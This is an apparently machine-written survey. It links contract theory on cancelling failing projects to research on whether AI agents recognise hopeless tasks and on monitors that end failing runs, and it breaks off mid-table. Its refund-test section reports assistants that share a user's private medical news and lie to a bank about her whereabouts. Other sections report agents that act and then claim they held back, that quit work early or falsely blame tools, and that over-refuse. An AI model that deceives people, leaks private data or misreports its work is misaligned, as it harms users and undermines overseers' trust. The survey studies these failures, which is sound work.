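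Without a payment for admissions, a manager who works hard earns 50 on average, or 5 after subtracting the effort, while one who idles earns nothing. With the payment, a hard-working manager still nets 5, but an idle one can admit failure and collect 20. The company can restore the incentive to work by raising the bonus to just over 150 and the admission payment to just over 30. Its average pay to a hard-working manager then rises from 50 to about 75. Since only half the projects are weak, the early warning is worth the extra 25 or so only if finishing a weak project would lose the company more than 50 on average.

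### Why cancelling a project hides effort

Levitt and Snyder analysed this trade-off in *Is no news bad news?* (1997). In their model, the manager chooses how hard to work, then privately learns the project's chance of success and reports it. The company can't observe the manager's effort, and it must pay at least a fixed minimum whatever the outcome.

A company doesn't have to pay a manager extra for an early warning if it lets the project finish anyway. For example, it might respond by licensing another technology as a backup. It still learns how the project ends and can pay the manager on that result alone, so the manager has no reason to lie. If the company cancels the project, nobody finds out whether it would have succeeded, and the company loses its only evidence of the manager's effort.

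When the company can cancel the project, the best contract pays most for success, least for a failure that the manager didn't predict, and something in between for admitting failure. The ratio of the admission payment to the success payment determines when the manager gives up. If admitting failure pays 30, success pays 150, and an unpredicted failure pays nothing, the manager does better to admit failure whenever the chance of success is below 20 percent. The company can therefore announce the payments and leave the decision to the manager.

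Levitt and Snyder also show that the company should let some losing projects continue. Suppose success would earn the company 600 and failure would cost it 400, so a project breaks even at a 40 percent chance of success. A project with a 39 percent chance loses only 10 on average. To make the manager give it up, the company would have to pay 39 percent of the success bonus to everyone who admitted failure, including managers who had idled.

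This policy is hard to keep to, because once a manager reports a 39 percent chance, the company would rather cancel. If the company can't commit in advance or leave the decision to the manager, it may do better not to ask for warnings.

A random check can remove most of the problem. Suppose the company goes back to a bonus of 100 and pays nothing for the admission itself. It cancels nine out of ten projects whose managers admit failure, lets the tenth finish, and pays 1,000 if that one succeeds. A manager with a weak project still expects 20 from admitting failure, while an idler expects nothing. A manager with a strong project expects 80 whether or not they admit failure, so they gain nothing by pretending the project is weak.

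Levitt and Snyder point out that, in principle, the company can get as close as it likes to the ideal result by making these checks rarer and the prize larger. This requires managers who don't mind risk and a company that can pay an unlimited prize. The checks serve the same purpose as the games that AlphaGo Zero plays to the end.

### When the manager can pocket the budget

In *The Financing of Innovation*, Bergemann and Hege (2005) study an investor who funds a research project that may never succeed. They explain in an earlier version that the entrepreneur controls the money and can divert it. The investor therefore has to offer a share of the eventual profit that is worth more to the entrepreneur than the money itself.

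In the earlier example of repeated attempts, each attempt cost 0.05, success was worth 1, and it was right to stop after six failures. Suppose the person making the attempts could pocket the 0.05 instead of spending it. An honest attempt would then have to bring that person at least 0.05 on average and return another 0.05 to the investor. The next attempt would need a 10 percent chance of success instead of 5 percent, so funding would stop after four failures.

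Success also ends the funding, which gives the entrepreneur a reason to delay it, so the investor has to pay even more for honest work. Bergemann and Hege find that funding stops too early whether or not the investor can observe how the entrepreneur uses the money. The investor slows the funding over time if they can observe this and speeds it up if they can't.

### Progress reports that nobody can check

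Sometimes the company needs to know whether a project is making progress, and only the manager can tell. Green and Taylor (2016), in *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress*, study a project with two stages. Only the manager sees when the first stage ends, but everyone can see when the project is complete. As in Bergemann and Hege's model, the manager can divert funds instead of working.

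A single deadline works well for a project with one stage, provided that the reward for finishing shrinks as time passes. But if the project has two stages, a manager who hasn't finished the first shortly before the deadline has little hope of finishing both, and so stops working. The company would like to dismiss the manager at that point, but if it dismissed everyone who reported no progress, managers would claim progress they hadn't made.

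Green and Taylor's solution starts with a soft deadline. A manager who reports progress by then gets a fairly short, fixed period to finish. Otherwise, the manager goes on probation, during which the company may end the project at random, with the same risk at every moment, until the manager reports progress.

The short final period discourages false reports. Suppose a manager who works has a 5 percent chance each week of finishing the current stage, and the final period lasts 20 weeks. A manager who has finished the first stage has a 64 percent chance of completing the project in time, while one who lied still has both stages to do and has only a 26 percent chance.

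Random termination keeps the manager working because there is no known last day on which further effort becomes pointless. The company can get the same effect by drawing a random end date in advance and keeping it secret. In a different model, however, *Optimal Project Management* (2026) finds that the manager's effort falls to zero as the project approaches the termination threshold, even under the best contract.

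Green and Taylor also show that the company can benefit from making reports slightly burdensome to submit, for example by requiring paperwork. But they assume that everyone knows the project is good, so it would always be worth finishing if the manager could be trusted. Their contract gets the manager to admit slow progress, not that the task is hopeless.

A manager can also use bad news as an excuse. In *Setbacks, Shutdowns, and Overruns*, Feng, Taylor and colleagues (2024) consider a contractor who hides idleness by inventing setbacks, or by holding back real ones to report later. The best contract again has a soft deadline, with a bonus for early delivery. After a late setback, the company chooses at random between cancelling the project and granting the shortest useful extension. The project can therefore run far over schedule and still be cancelled. A user faces a similar problem when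 a coding agent blames a broken tool for its lack of progress.

### Payments that shrink as the deadline approaches

*Designing Deadlines* (Madsen, 2022) describes the situation closest to that of the manager at the start of this section. A company doesn't know how long a project will remain worthwhile and relies on an expert who does know but wants to stay employed. The best contract combines a deadline with payments that decline as the deadline approaches.

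The payments decline because an expert who ends the project later gives up fewer months of the premium of 5. With six months left, the expert gives up 30, so the company must pay at least that much. With three months left it needs to pay only 15, and at the deadline nothing. Waiting a month earns the expert another 5 in salary but lowers the payment by 5, so the expert gains nothing by delaying. *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn* (2023) gives a related reason for declining rewards. If later reports paid at least as well, a forecaster could stop working at once and submit a later report without having learned anything.

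With a shorter deadline, the company can pay the expert less to be honest, because the expert has less salary to lose, but some projects end that should have had more time. Madsen found in an earlier version of the work, *Optimal project termination with an informed agent* (2016), that the best contract sometimes stops a project too early but never too late. When the company can also learn from the project's output, the deadline starts out hard and softens as performance declines.

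### Tolerating early failure

The contracts described so far are meant to get people to work and report honestly. Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, asks how to get them to try a new method when a familiar one is safer. In the model, a manager is employed for two periods and can use the old method, try the new one or do nothing.

Suppose an old method succeeds 70 percent of the time, while a new method has a 55 percent chance of always working and otherwise never works. Over two periods, using the old method twice gives 1.4 successes on average. Trying the new method first, and returning to the old one if it fails, gives 1.415. The experiment is barely worthwhile, but a manager whose pay depends on first-period success will choose the old method.

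Manso therefore recommends paying nothing for early success and a lot for later success. Paying for an early failure can even make sense. In the example, a first-period failure is 1.5 times as likely with the new method as with the old, while two successes are only 1.12 times as likely, so the failure is better evidence that the manager tried the new method. But an idler fails even more often, so the company also has to increase the reward for later success. The company has to commit to the whole plan in advance, because a series of short contracts costs more and sometimes can't encourage exploration at all.

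Ederer and Manso tested this in a laboratory in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (2013). They randomly assigned 293 people to five pay schemes and had them run a simulated lemonade stand for 20 periods. A letter from the previous manager described a decent strategy in the business district, but the most profitable location was near a school and needed a very different recipe and price.

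| Pay scheme | People | Choices outside the business district, periods 1–10 | People at the best location in the final period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 51 | 60% | 60% |
| Half of all profits | 46 | 51% | 40% |
| Half of profits from periods 11–20 | 47 | 82% | 80% |
| As above, but the game ends after period 10 if profits are low | 71 | 47% | 45% |
| As above, with a payment of 250 francs if the game ends early | 78 | 59% | 65% |

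Paying only for later profits worked best, and it didn't cause idling in the ten unpaid periods. People on this scheme spent more time on their decisions and kept better records than people on a fixed wage. The threat of early termination removed the benefit, probably because participants could avoid termination by staying in the business district.

The evidence for the payment on failure is weaker. The final percentages in the last two rows leave out everyone whose game ended early, 13 people without the payment and 21 with it. When Ederer and Manso included everyone, using each person's last location before the cut-off, the payment no longer had a statistically significant effect on finding the best location. It did increase exploration in the first ten periods, but that effect was barely significant.

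Participants also had little reason to fail on purpose. The payment was worth $2.50, while a participant who played another ten periods and earned the later-profits group's average of 111 francs per period would have received about $5.55 as half the profits. The game ended automatically when profits were too low, so nobody had to admit failure. The experiment supports tolerance for early failure, but it doesn't test whether a payment makes people report that a project is hopeless.

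### Where the models agree and disagree

| Model | What the company can't observe | When projects stop |
|---|---|---|
| Levitt and Snyder | effort and the chance of success | some losing projects continue |
| Bergemann and Hege | how the entrepreneur uses the money, in one version | too early |
| Green and Taylor | use of the money and progress on the first stage | sometimes too early, since every project is good |
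| Madsen | whether the project is still worthwhile | sometimes too early, never too late |
| Manso | whether the manager explores, repeats or idles | too early or too late, depending on the costs |

Several of these contracts discourage delay with a deadline or with payments that fall over time. They also keep the payment for bad news below the prize for success. Manso's model is the exception, because someone who fails twice can earn more than someone who succeeds early and then fails. *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings* (2026) suggests lowering the payment for reporting a finding until the worker is only just willing to report it, and raising the bonus for success instead.

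Every contract also needs some evidence of effort, such as a visible final result or an occasional check. If the company can observe the project halfway through, it doesn't have to rely on the manager's word. *The Power of Information for Intermediate States in Contract Design* (2026) compares contracts that can end a project at that point with contracts that pay only for the final outcome. Both recent papers are mathematical, and neither tests its contracts on AI agents.

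The models differ on when projects should stop because they are built around different problems. Levitt and Snyder's company keeps some losing projects alive to preserve the incentive to work, while Bergemann and Hege's investor stops early because inducing honest work is too expensive. A developer therefore can't conclude from this literature alone that an AI agent should be more or less persistent. That depends on which hidden behaviour the developer most needs to prevent.

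### A trained model draws no wage

An AI agent has no salary to lose, so the 30 that the company pays for time has no equivalent in training unless the trainer rewards each step. Rewards also cost the trainer no money, so the trainer can raise the success bonus from 100 to 150, which would be expensive for a company.

Most of these models also set a minimum on pay, so an admission has to earn something. A trainer, however, can use negative rewards. In the manager example, success could earn 120, an admission 0 and an unreported failure −30. A weak project would then earn 0 on average whether the manager stayed silent or admitted failure, so any small reward for honesty would be enough. Hard work would earn 45 on average, just enough to cover the effort, and an idler would earn nothing. The bonus can be smaller than 150 because an idler no longer earns anything by admitting failure.

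The idler's counterpart in training is an agent that concedes every task at the first step. Step penalties alone can cause this when success is rare, even if the agent doesn't dislike work, and a reward for conceding makes it more likely.

Unlike companies, trainers can restart an abandoned run from the point where the agent gave up and see whether further work succeeds. This makes Levitt and Snyder's random check practical wherever a reliable verifier exists. Their enormous, rare prize is less practical. A manager can work out its value from the contract, but a model learns from the rewards it receives and might go through thousands of runs without receiving this one.

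Manso's advice is easier to follow. A reward based only on the final test already avoids penalizing failed experiments along the way, as the best scheme in the lemonade experiment did. A reward for every test that passes during the run is more like a share of all profits, and could encourage an agent to keep refining a partial fix instead of trying a different approach.

The economists' manager also knows the project's chance of success and chooses whatever pays best. An AI agent may do neither.

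## Do current AI agents stop when a task is hopeless?

A language-model agent may keep working on a hopeless task because it fails to detect the problem, or because it detects the problem but still predicts success. It may also predict failure and continue anyway. Each fault needs a different remedy, so it matters which ones current agents have.

### When a necessary tool is missing

Cheng and colleagues tested whether agents notice a missing tool by giving nine models 1,036 infeasible tasks they had made from four public benchmarks. Averaged over the benchmarks, GPT-5.5 wrongly went ahead with 23.5 percent of the tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro with 54.6 percent and Qwen3.5-9B with 73.9 percent. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had completed more of the original tasks than any other model, so a model that is good at completing tasks isn't necessarily good at spotting infeasible ones.

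These rates probably make the models look better than they are. Cheng and colleagues told each model to judge first whether the task was feasible, and to reply with a stop signal if a required tool was missing. Few users ask for such a check, and an agent that starts work without one may miss the problem more often.

Agents went ahead with far fewer infeasible tasks when one model worked out which steps and tools a task needed before another model carried them out. The rate of these false continues fell to between 2.6 and 19.6 percent. Qwen3.5-122B went ahead with 57.8 percent of the infeasible tasks on its own, but only 4.1 percent when it planned for GPT-5.5. These figures cover only infeasible tasks, so a planner that rejected every task would get the best possible score, zero.

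More reasoning had mixed effects. It cut false continues by 14.6 points in two of the Qwen3.5 models but raised them by 4.7 points in the largest, which tended to suggest trying outside services instead of stopping. Larger models weren't reliably better either. Llama 3.1 did worse with 405 billion parameters than with 70 billion because the larger model was more likely to keep proposing alternatives.

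Models that continue with an infeasible task may make little effort to complete it. Cheng and colleagues checked by hand 100 cases listed as correct completions of infeasible tasks, and in 91 of them the model had given a final answer without calling any of the required tools. They suggest that the models had memorised the answers. But for each model, the number of tasks listed as correctly completed equals the number of false continues (678 for Qwen3.5-9B and 223 for GPT-5.5), so the list probably includes wrong answers too and is weak evidence of memorisation. Some of the answers may be invented.

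Models also fail to recognise impossible tasks in other settings. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) tested several systems, some built on GPT-4o, on planning puzzles. They recognised an unsolvable puzzle in only 32 of 360 runs. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) used 6,069 instructions that a robot should not carry out as given. Models that plan for robots abstained on between 9.2 percent (Qwen 3.5 27B) and 39.0 percent (Gemini 2.5 Flash) of these instructions. They did best when the object in the instruction was absent and worst when the instruction could refer to several objects. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) reports that models also attempt number puzzles that are too hard for them.

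### Knowing that a tool is useless and still using it

An agent can see from its tool list that a tool is missing, but it has to learn from experience that a tool has stopped working. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) built a search tool whose failures they could control. Each question needed two facts from a set of ten paragraphs, and the agent had eight actions to search and answer. When the tool failed, it returned a paragraph from a different question. In some runs it failed throughout, while in others it recovered after one, two or three failures, so a good agent should try again after the first failure but eventually give up on the tool if it keeps failing.

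After each result, Zhang and colleagues asked a copy of the agent whether the result was useful, then discarded the copy so the question couldn't affect the run. The copies called a broken tool's results useless 97 to 100 percent of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents gave an answer on at most 7 percent of questions. They usually kept searching until they ran out of actions.

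The agents often kept going when answering would have been better. Claude Haiku 4.5 got five useless results in a row on 284 questions and chose to answer only one of them. When the software forced it to answer at that point, it got 114 right from memory.

Optimism doesn't fully explain this. Zhang and colleagues also asked the agents to estimate their chances of success if they continued and if they answered immediately. Qwen3-8B overestimated the value of continuing, but Llama-3.1-8B underestimated the value of answering, and Qwen2.5-7B overestimated the value of answering. Llama-3.1-8B's own forecasts favoured answering immediately at 595 points in its runs, but it did so at only 32 of them.

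### Comparing agents at the same step

If a tool fails from the start, useless results accumulate as time passes. An agent that answers more often after five useless results than after two may therefore be responding only to the elapsed time rather than to the results.

Zhang and colleagues therefore compare different histories at the same step. Suppose an agent has seen four results. In one history it judged all four useless, and in another it judged only the second result useful. If it answers 50 percent of the time after the first history and 20 percent after the other, the difference is 0.30. Time can't explain this difference because both histories are equally long. An agent that stops based only on elapsed time or a deadline would score zero.

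The four open models that ran without help scored between −0.11 and −0.02. A negative score can be reasonable, because an agent that has found something useful has a good reason to answer. But a separate analysis that accounted for earlier useful results also found no sign that further useless results made the three smaller models more likely to stop.

The original prompt didn't mention the limit of eight actions or that an unanswered question counted as wrong, so the models may have had no reason to stop searching. When Zhang and colleagues added both facts and an action counter, the smaller models did answer, but with a failing tool, 51 to 79 percent of their answers came on the last action. With a limit of 16 actions, they moved their answers to the sixteenth and made about twice as many calls, but got no more answers right.

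Waiting until the deadline is reasonable if searching costs nothing, but makes less sense when each call costs 0.05 and a correct answer is worth 1. The smaller models still waited for the deadline when Zhang and colleagues stated that price in another version of the prompt.

### A rule in the prompt and a rule in the software

Zhang and colleagues then tried a simple stopping rule that told the agent to answer after it judged five results in a row useless. In one version, they wrote the rule into the prompt. In another, the software around the agent enforced it by removing every option except answering. The table shows the share of correct answers, averaged over runs with a working tool and runs with five patterns of failure.

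| Model | No help | Rule in the prompt | Limit in the prompt | Rule in the software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.2% | 20.6% | 32.8% | 23.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.3% | 26.7% | 31.2% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.8% | 43.9% | 46.4% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.9% | 52.6% | 58.1% | 57.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.1% | – | – | 59.8% |

The enforced rule helped all five models, and most of them stopped at the same point when the limit doubled. When the rule was instead written in the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B followed it only partly, while Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B answered early regardless of their own judgments. Claude Haiku 4.5 also followed the rule only partly in a smaller test not included in the table. Showing the smaller models a running count of their useless results didn't make them stop based on that count either.

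The table overstates the gain from good timing. The real rule did only 1.1 to 2.9 points better than a random signal that marked actions "useless" equally often, so much of the improvement seems to come from making the agent answer before it runs out of actions. Stating the limit has the same benefit, which may be why it sometimes matched or beat the enforced rule.

The experiment also gives full credit for a correct guess from memory. It shows how an agent can give up on a tool, but an agent that can't fix a program has no such guess to offer and would need to concede. The limit of five useless results suits tools that recover after at most three failures. If recovery takes longer, an agent following the rule can quit just too soon.

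Claude Sonnet 5 was a partial exception. Without help, it was somewhat more likely to stop after a longer failure. But it still used up its actions on 45 percent of the questions where the enforced rule would have taken effect. Enforcing the rule raised its success rate with a permanently broken tool from 40 to 51 percent.

Giving agents an alternative didn't solve the problem either. Zhang and colleagues added a slower backup search that always worked. When the main tool failed throughout, Llama-3.1-8B had switched to the backup by its fourth action on only 17 percent of questions. Its success rate was 5 percent, compared with 50 percent when the main tool worked.

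### Forecasts that stay optimistic

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, studied forecasts over a whole run. They recorded an agent working without a budget limit, then replayed the record to the same model, stopping after each turn to ask how much more budget the task would need. The model could give a range or say that the task was impossible. Because the forecasts were made after the run, they couldn't change how the agent worked.

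The test covered five models from 2025 and 2026 on four kinds of task: Sokoban box-pushing puzzles, searches for facts, software bugs from SWE-bench, and running a simulated warehouse. On every kind of task, every model underestimated the budget it still needed more often than it overestimated it. In runs that eventually failed, after 60 percent of the budget was gone, the models still called the task feasible more than 70 percent of the time. Their forecasts of success dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

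Even these forecasts were useful. When Lin and colleagues ended each run at the first forecast of "impossible", they saved 28 to 64 percent of the tokens in failed runs, but the success rate fell by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

| Model | Tokens saved on failed runs | Failed runs stopped | "Impossible" forecasts in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 64.1% | 124 of 215 | 6.6% |
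| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.7% | 123 of 221 | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.6% | 101 of 183 | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 38.8% | 140 of 306 | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.2% | 62 of 169 | 2.2% |

Savings this large are compatible with such late alarms because the policy needs only one alarm to stop a run. If a model has an independent 10 percent chance of outputting "impossible" at each of ten points, about 65 percent of runs will trigger an alarm, even though 90 percent of the forecasts are optimistic. The same arithmetic applies to successful runs, so the last column, which counts forecasts, understates the share of successful runs that the policy would stop.

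Suppose that 60 of 100 runs succeed and every run uses the same number of tokens. Halving the tokens used on the 40 failures saves as many tokens as 20 full runs use. If the policy also loses three successes, it is still worthwhile unless a success is worth more than the tokens for about seven runs. The reported savings leave out the tokens that the forecasts use, and they were close to zero on the fact searches, where most runs were too short for an alarm to help.

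Lin and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to make these forecasts for Sokoban. Supervised training on example forecasts raised its accuracy at telling feasible tasks from impossible ones from 25.5 percent to about 90 percent. That may be less impressive than it sounds, because weak models fail most of these puzzles. Qwen3-235B solved only 7 percent of them, so labeling every one of its runs "impossible" would be correct about 93 percent of the time.

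Forecasting the remaining cost was harder. The share of predicted ranges that contained the true cost rose from 10.5 to 47 percent after supervised training followed by reinforcement learning. With reinforcement learning alone, the model either called everything impossible or gave answers in an invalid format. Models trained on one kind of task kept only 17 to 36 percent of the reward on another.

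More recent models are also too optimistic. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, engineering tasks that take hours, such as designing an aircraft. The final score depends on cases the agent can't see. When shown the records of their own runs, all 14 models overestimated their scores on those cases, by an average of 21 points out of 100. Yet the version an agent chose to submit was on average less than two points worse than its best. The agents could tell which of their attempts was better without knowing how good it was, which an agent needs to know to decide whether to continue.

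### Holding back from a harmful step

Carrying on with a task can do harm beyond wasting tokens. *AgentAbstain* tests this with 263 pairs of tasks that differ in one detail. The agent should complete one task in each pair and hold back on the other, so an agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pair right. Of 17 models released up to spring 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, getting both tasks right in 59.5 percent of pairs. On average, the models passed 80.6 percent of the tasks they should complete and 59.1 percent of those where they should hold back.

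Agents did better when the problem was obvious. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 correctly held back on every broken-tool task whose working version they had completed. Across all models, agents got only 28 percent of pairs right when the tools returned conflicting evidence. When the problem appeared only during the work, 74 percent of the failures came after the agent had seen the relevant tool result. The agent may not have understood the result in those cases, but it didn't fail to look at it.

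Some agents acted first and declined afterwards. Several models cancelled a flight and only then pointed out that the request to rebook it contained a contradiction, leaving the user without a seat. Agents acted and then said they had held back in 2.6 percent of the runs that called for restraint. This was more common with GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which did it in about one in ten of the runs where they could change something. In another 17.8 percent of runs, the agents took no harmful action but never said they were declining, so a user might not know that the work had not been done.

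Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better at holding back (79.0 percent) than at acting (76.5 percent). It failed nearly a quarter of the tasks it should have completed, though some of those failures may have been mistakes rather than refusals.

Instructions can make some agents much more likely to stop. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 144 simulated scenarios in which a vague request could cause harm, such as unlocking a door for the wrong person. One prompt gave the agent the option to quit. Another required it to quit if it couldn't rule out bad consequences or needed more information. The table shows how often five of the models quit.

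| Model | Told that it may quit | Told when it must quit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.7% | 11.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.6% | 18.8% |
| GPT-4o | 29.9% | 57.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 34.0% | 72.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7% | 0.0% |

On a scale from 0 to 3, the stricter prompt raised safety by an average of 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by an average of only 0.03, though GPT-4o's helpfulness fell by 0.31. The average loss was small partly because most models scored only about 1 for helpfulness to begin with. Every scenario also contained a risk, so the experiment can't show how often the same prompt would make an agent abandon ordinary work. Another limitation is that a language model did the scoring. Still, the results show that the option to quit changes little by itself for some models, and that telling them explicitly when to quit can matter more.

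### An impossible refund

Vals AI's *How Far Will AI Assistants Go for a Refund They Can’t Get?* (2026) describes a test of six newer assistants. The user wanted £350 back for a cancelled train but had missed the 28-day deadline by a week. She told her assistant to try everything possible, said she would do nothing herself, and was then unavailable for 12 simulated weeks. The assistants could read the real web, but a language model played everyone they messaged.

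Grok 4.7, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Muse Spark 1.3 all asked the bank to reverse the payment, and the bank refused every time. Grok sent 187 messages in 15 simulated days, including 50 to a member of parliament's office, while Claude Opus sent eight in 12 weeks. GPT-6 Astra wrote 14 times to free legal clinics at universities. Claude Fable found a message in the user's inbox about her mother's illness, told five organisations about it and falsely gave it as the reason for the late claim. When the bank asked for identity checks, Gemini said that the user was abroad, and later that she was somewhere without a phone signal.

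The test gives little evidence about whether the assistants recognized that the refund was out of reach. The user had told them to keep trying, so some of their persistence was obedience, and asking the bank or a regulator about a missed deadline is sensible. A run ended only with a refund or at a limit, so the assistants could stop sending messages but had no formal way to give up. Vals AI also used just one scenario. But the user didn't ask the assistants to lie or share her family's medical news, and the difference between 8 and 187 messages suggests that assistants with the same instruction can have very different thresholds for stopping.

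### Agents that quit too early

Agents also abandon work that they could have continued. In *SkillHorizon*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) built 1,050 business tasks, such as publishing sets of linked documents, and checked that a program could complete each one with the tools provided. When agents submitted a final answer that failed, they sometimes did so with less than a quarter of the goals met and more than half of the permitted tool calls unused. This was true of 2.4 percent of failed answers on the smallest tasks and 54.0 percent on the largest.

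The next table shows the median for failed final answers from two of the five models.

| Task size in tokens | Gemini 3.8 Flash: goals met | Gemini 3.8 Flash: calls unused | GPT-5.6 Sol: goals met | GPT-5.6 Sol: calls unused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64,000 | 66.7% | 18.1% | 66.7% | 8.7% |
| 256,000 | 25.0% | 44.7% | 45.6% | 14.5% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 96.1% | 17.1% | 53.9% |

In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol submitted its final answer after completing 11 of 81 pages and using a tenth of its calls. When the software prompted it to confirm, the model submitted again without doing any more work.

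The tasks were feasible, but they might still have been too hard for these agents, in which case quitting could be sensible. A comparison on 50 finance tasks makes that less likely. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 18 percent of them with the original agent software and 84 percent with OpenAI's Codex software, so the model was capable of most of them. The switch also changed the tools and the handling of long histories, so the comparison doesn't show which change raised the completion rate.

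Liu and colleagues don't separate agents that admitted the work was unfinished from agents that claimed success, so some of these early endings may not be concessions. Agents seem to rarely declare solvable tasks impossible. In the planning puzzles, they did so in 1 of 1,440 runs.

Other reports also describe agents stopping early. In a case from *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), Qwen3.7-Max wrote a hypothesis, announced that it was stopping and ended its run after about 65 seconds, without doing any of the research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) followed two long projects in which the agents spent less than half their budget for paid model calls. One agent declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper. The same study quotes a note on the PostTrainBench leaderboard that someone had to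 prompt GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped early.

How often agents stop when a task is hopeless depends on the task and the software. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), 79 percent of unresolved runs timed out, and a smaller share exited early.

### Stopping by habit

When agents do stop, the reason may have little to do with the state of the task. In *Compiled Agency* (2026), coding agents developed programs that play games. Agents that reached the highest results stopped soon afterwards, but the rest tended to stop after a certain amount of text had built up, and that amount depended mostly on the model. Some sessions with GPT-5.6 Sol were exceptions and ran up to 16 times as long as usual.

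Cole and colleagues found a similar pattern in models from autumn 2026. Across time limits that varied 128-fold, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol used almost all the time they had. Claude Fable 5.2 stopped after 82 to 88 percent of the limit, and Claude Opus 5.5 after 60 to 75 percent. Stopping the same task after a fixed share of the limit can't be right at every limit.

Another experiment changed only the time limit that Claude Opus 5.5 was given in its instructions. When it was told it had eight hours instead of four to design an aircraft, its score rose by 14.3 points, although most of the eight-hour runs finished within four hours and no run reached its limit. With the four-hour limit, it often stopped after about an hour. This was a mistake, because it had three more hours and could have done better work.

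These tasks have no pass mark, so they show when agents stop improving a solution but not whether agents would recognise a hopeless task. More time isn't always useful. On two other tasks, an extra hour in a new run added only half a point on average.

### Noticing, forecasting or acting?

Agents sometimes fail at each of these abilities, but they fail most consistently at acting on the evidence. Zhang and colleagues show this most clearly, because they recorded the agents' judgments and forecasts separately from their actions. Chen and colleagues tested a GPT-5.5 agent on blocked tasks, and it also found the obstacle far more often than it responded correctly.

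Agents are very bad at noticing that a task is hopeless when something they need, such as a tool, is missing, or when they have to prove that no plan exists. Making the agent list what a task requires before it starts seems to help. Agents' forecasts of their own success are too optimistic, but they are informative enough for a simple stopping policy to save many tokens, provided that carrying out the policy isn't left to the agent's own habits.

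Early quitting also suggests that agents don't base the decision to stop closely enough on evidence about the task. An agent that stops at three-quarters of any time limit will give up too soon on some tasks and too late on others. A general instruction to persist, or to quit more readily, will reduce one of these errors and increase the other. Reducing both requires tying the decision more closely to the evidence.

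How far this applies to the newest models is less certain. The tests with infeasible tasks mostly used GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and earlier models, and Claude Sonnet 5's decisions to stop already matched the evidence better than those of the other agents Zhang and colleagues tested. The refund test and OWE-Bench show unusual persistence and habitual stopping in Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, but neither measures how often these models recognise that a task can't be done.

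## Can an outside monitor stop failing runs without killing good ones?

Agents often carry on after they have found the obstacle, so developers have tried letting a separate program decide when to stop. The monitor scores how likely a run is to fail while it is in progress, and ends the run when the score passes a threshold. Go engines resign in much the same way, and the enforced rule that made search agents answer after five useless results was also a simple monitor. Newer monitors are trained on thousands of finished runs to recognise failure, but their scores are often wrong.

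### What a monitor has to earn

A monitor costs money to run and will sometimes stop a run that would have succeeded. The cost per success accounts for both:

cost per success = (cost of the agent's work + cost of monitoring) / successes that remain.

Suppose 100 runs cost $1 each and 60 succeed, so each success costs $1.67. A monitor costs $3 and avoids $15 of work by stopping runs early, but it also stops three runs that would have succeeded. The total is then $88 for 57 successes, or $1.54 each. If the monitor cost $12, the total would be $97, or $1.70 per success, which is worse than having no monitor.

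Suppose stopping runs early saves a share *g* of what the agent would otherwise cost, monitoring adds a share *m* of that same cost, and a share *r* of successes is lost. The cost per success is then multiplied by (1 − *g* + *m*)/(1 − *r*), so it falls only when *g* is greater than *m* + *r*.

This measure suits a company that always has more similar tasks to run, because it can spend the savings on them. In the example, $100 now buys about 65 successes instead of 60. A company that has only these 100 tasks saves $12 but loses three finished jobs, so it is worse off if a finished job is worth more than $4.

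In *AgentStop*, Pham, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026) similarly measure waste, but in energy, for agents that run on a laptop. They include the energy spent on failed runs, on good runs that the monitor stopped, and on the monitor itself. The monitor relies mainly on the probabilities that the agent's model assigned to its own words, which add almost no overhead to collect. It cut waste by 15 to 20 percent and stopped fewer than 5 percent of the runs that would have succeeded.

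### How StopLoss learns to recognise failure

Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, trained a monitor on finished runs from 4,867 programming tasks. They labeled each stretch of a run according to whether the run passed its final tests. Every stretch of a failed run is labeled "abort", even those where the agent was doing sensible work. Stretches of a successful run are labeled "continue", except for the last two steps, which are labeled "deliver". These labels are crude but need no human judgment.

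A language model with 7 billion parameters learns to predict the label from the step number and the last three steps. Its score is the probability it gives to "abort", averaged over five separately trained copies. It checks a run at step 5 and every third step after that. Each check costs about 0.025 cents because the input is short and the model writes no reasoning.

To set the threshold for GPT agents, Liang and colleagues took the highest score from each of 90 successful runs and chose a value that at most 5 percent of those scores would cross. The highest score matters because a single crossing ends the run. The researchers then replayed complete runs on new tasks to see where the monitor would have stopped each run.

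The tests covered 425 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which people have checked for feasibility, and 213 from SWE-bench Pro, where runs cost more. The last column shows the cheapest result from three general-purpose models that scored the same parts of each run.

| Benchmark and agent | Successes kept | Failures stopped | Change in cost per success | Change with the cheapest general-purpose model |
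|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.0% | 5.0% | −4.5% | +8.4% |
| Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0% | 0.0% | +0.2% | +10.3% |
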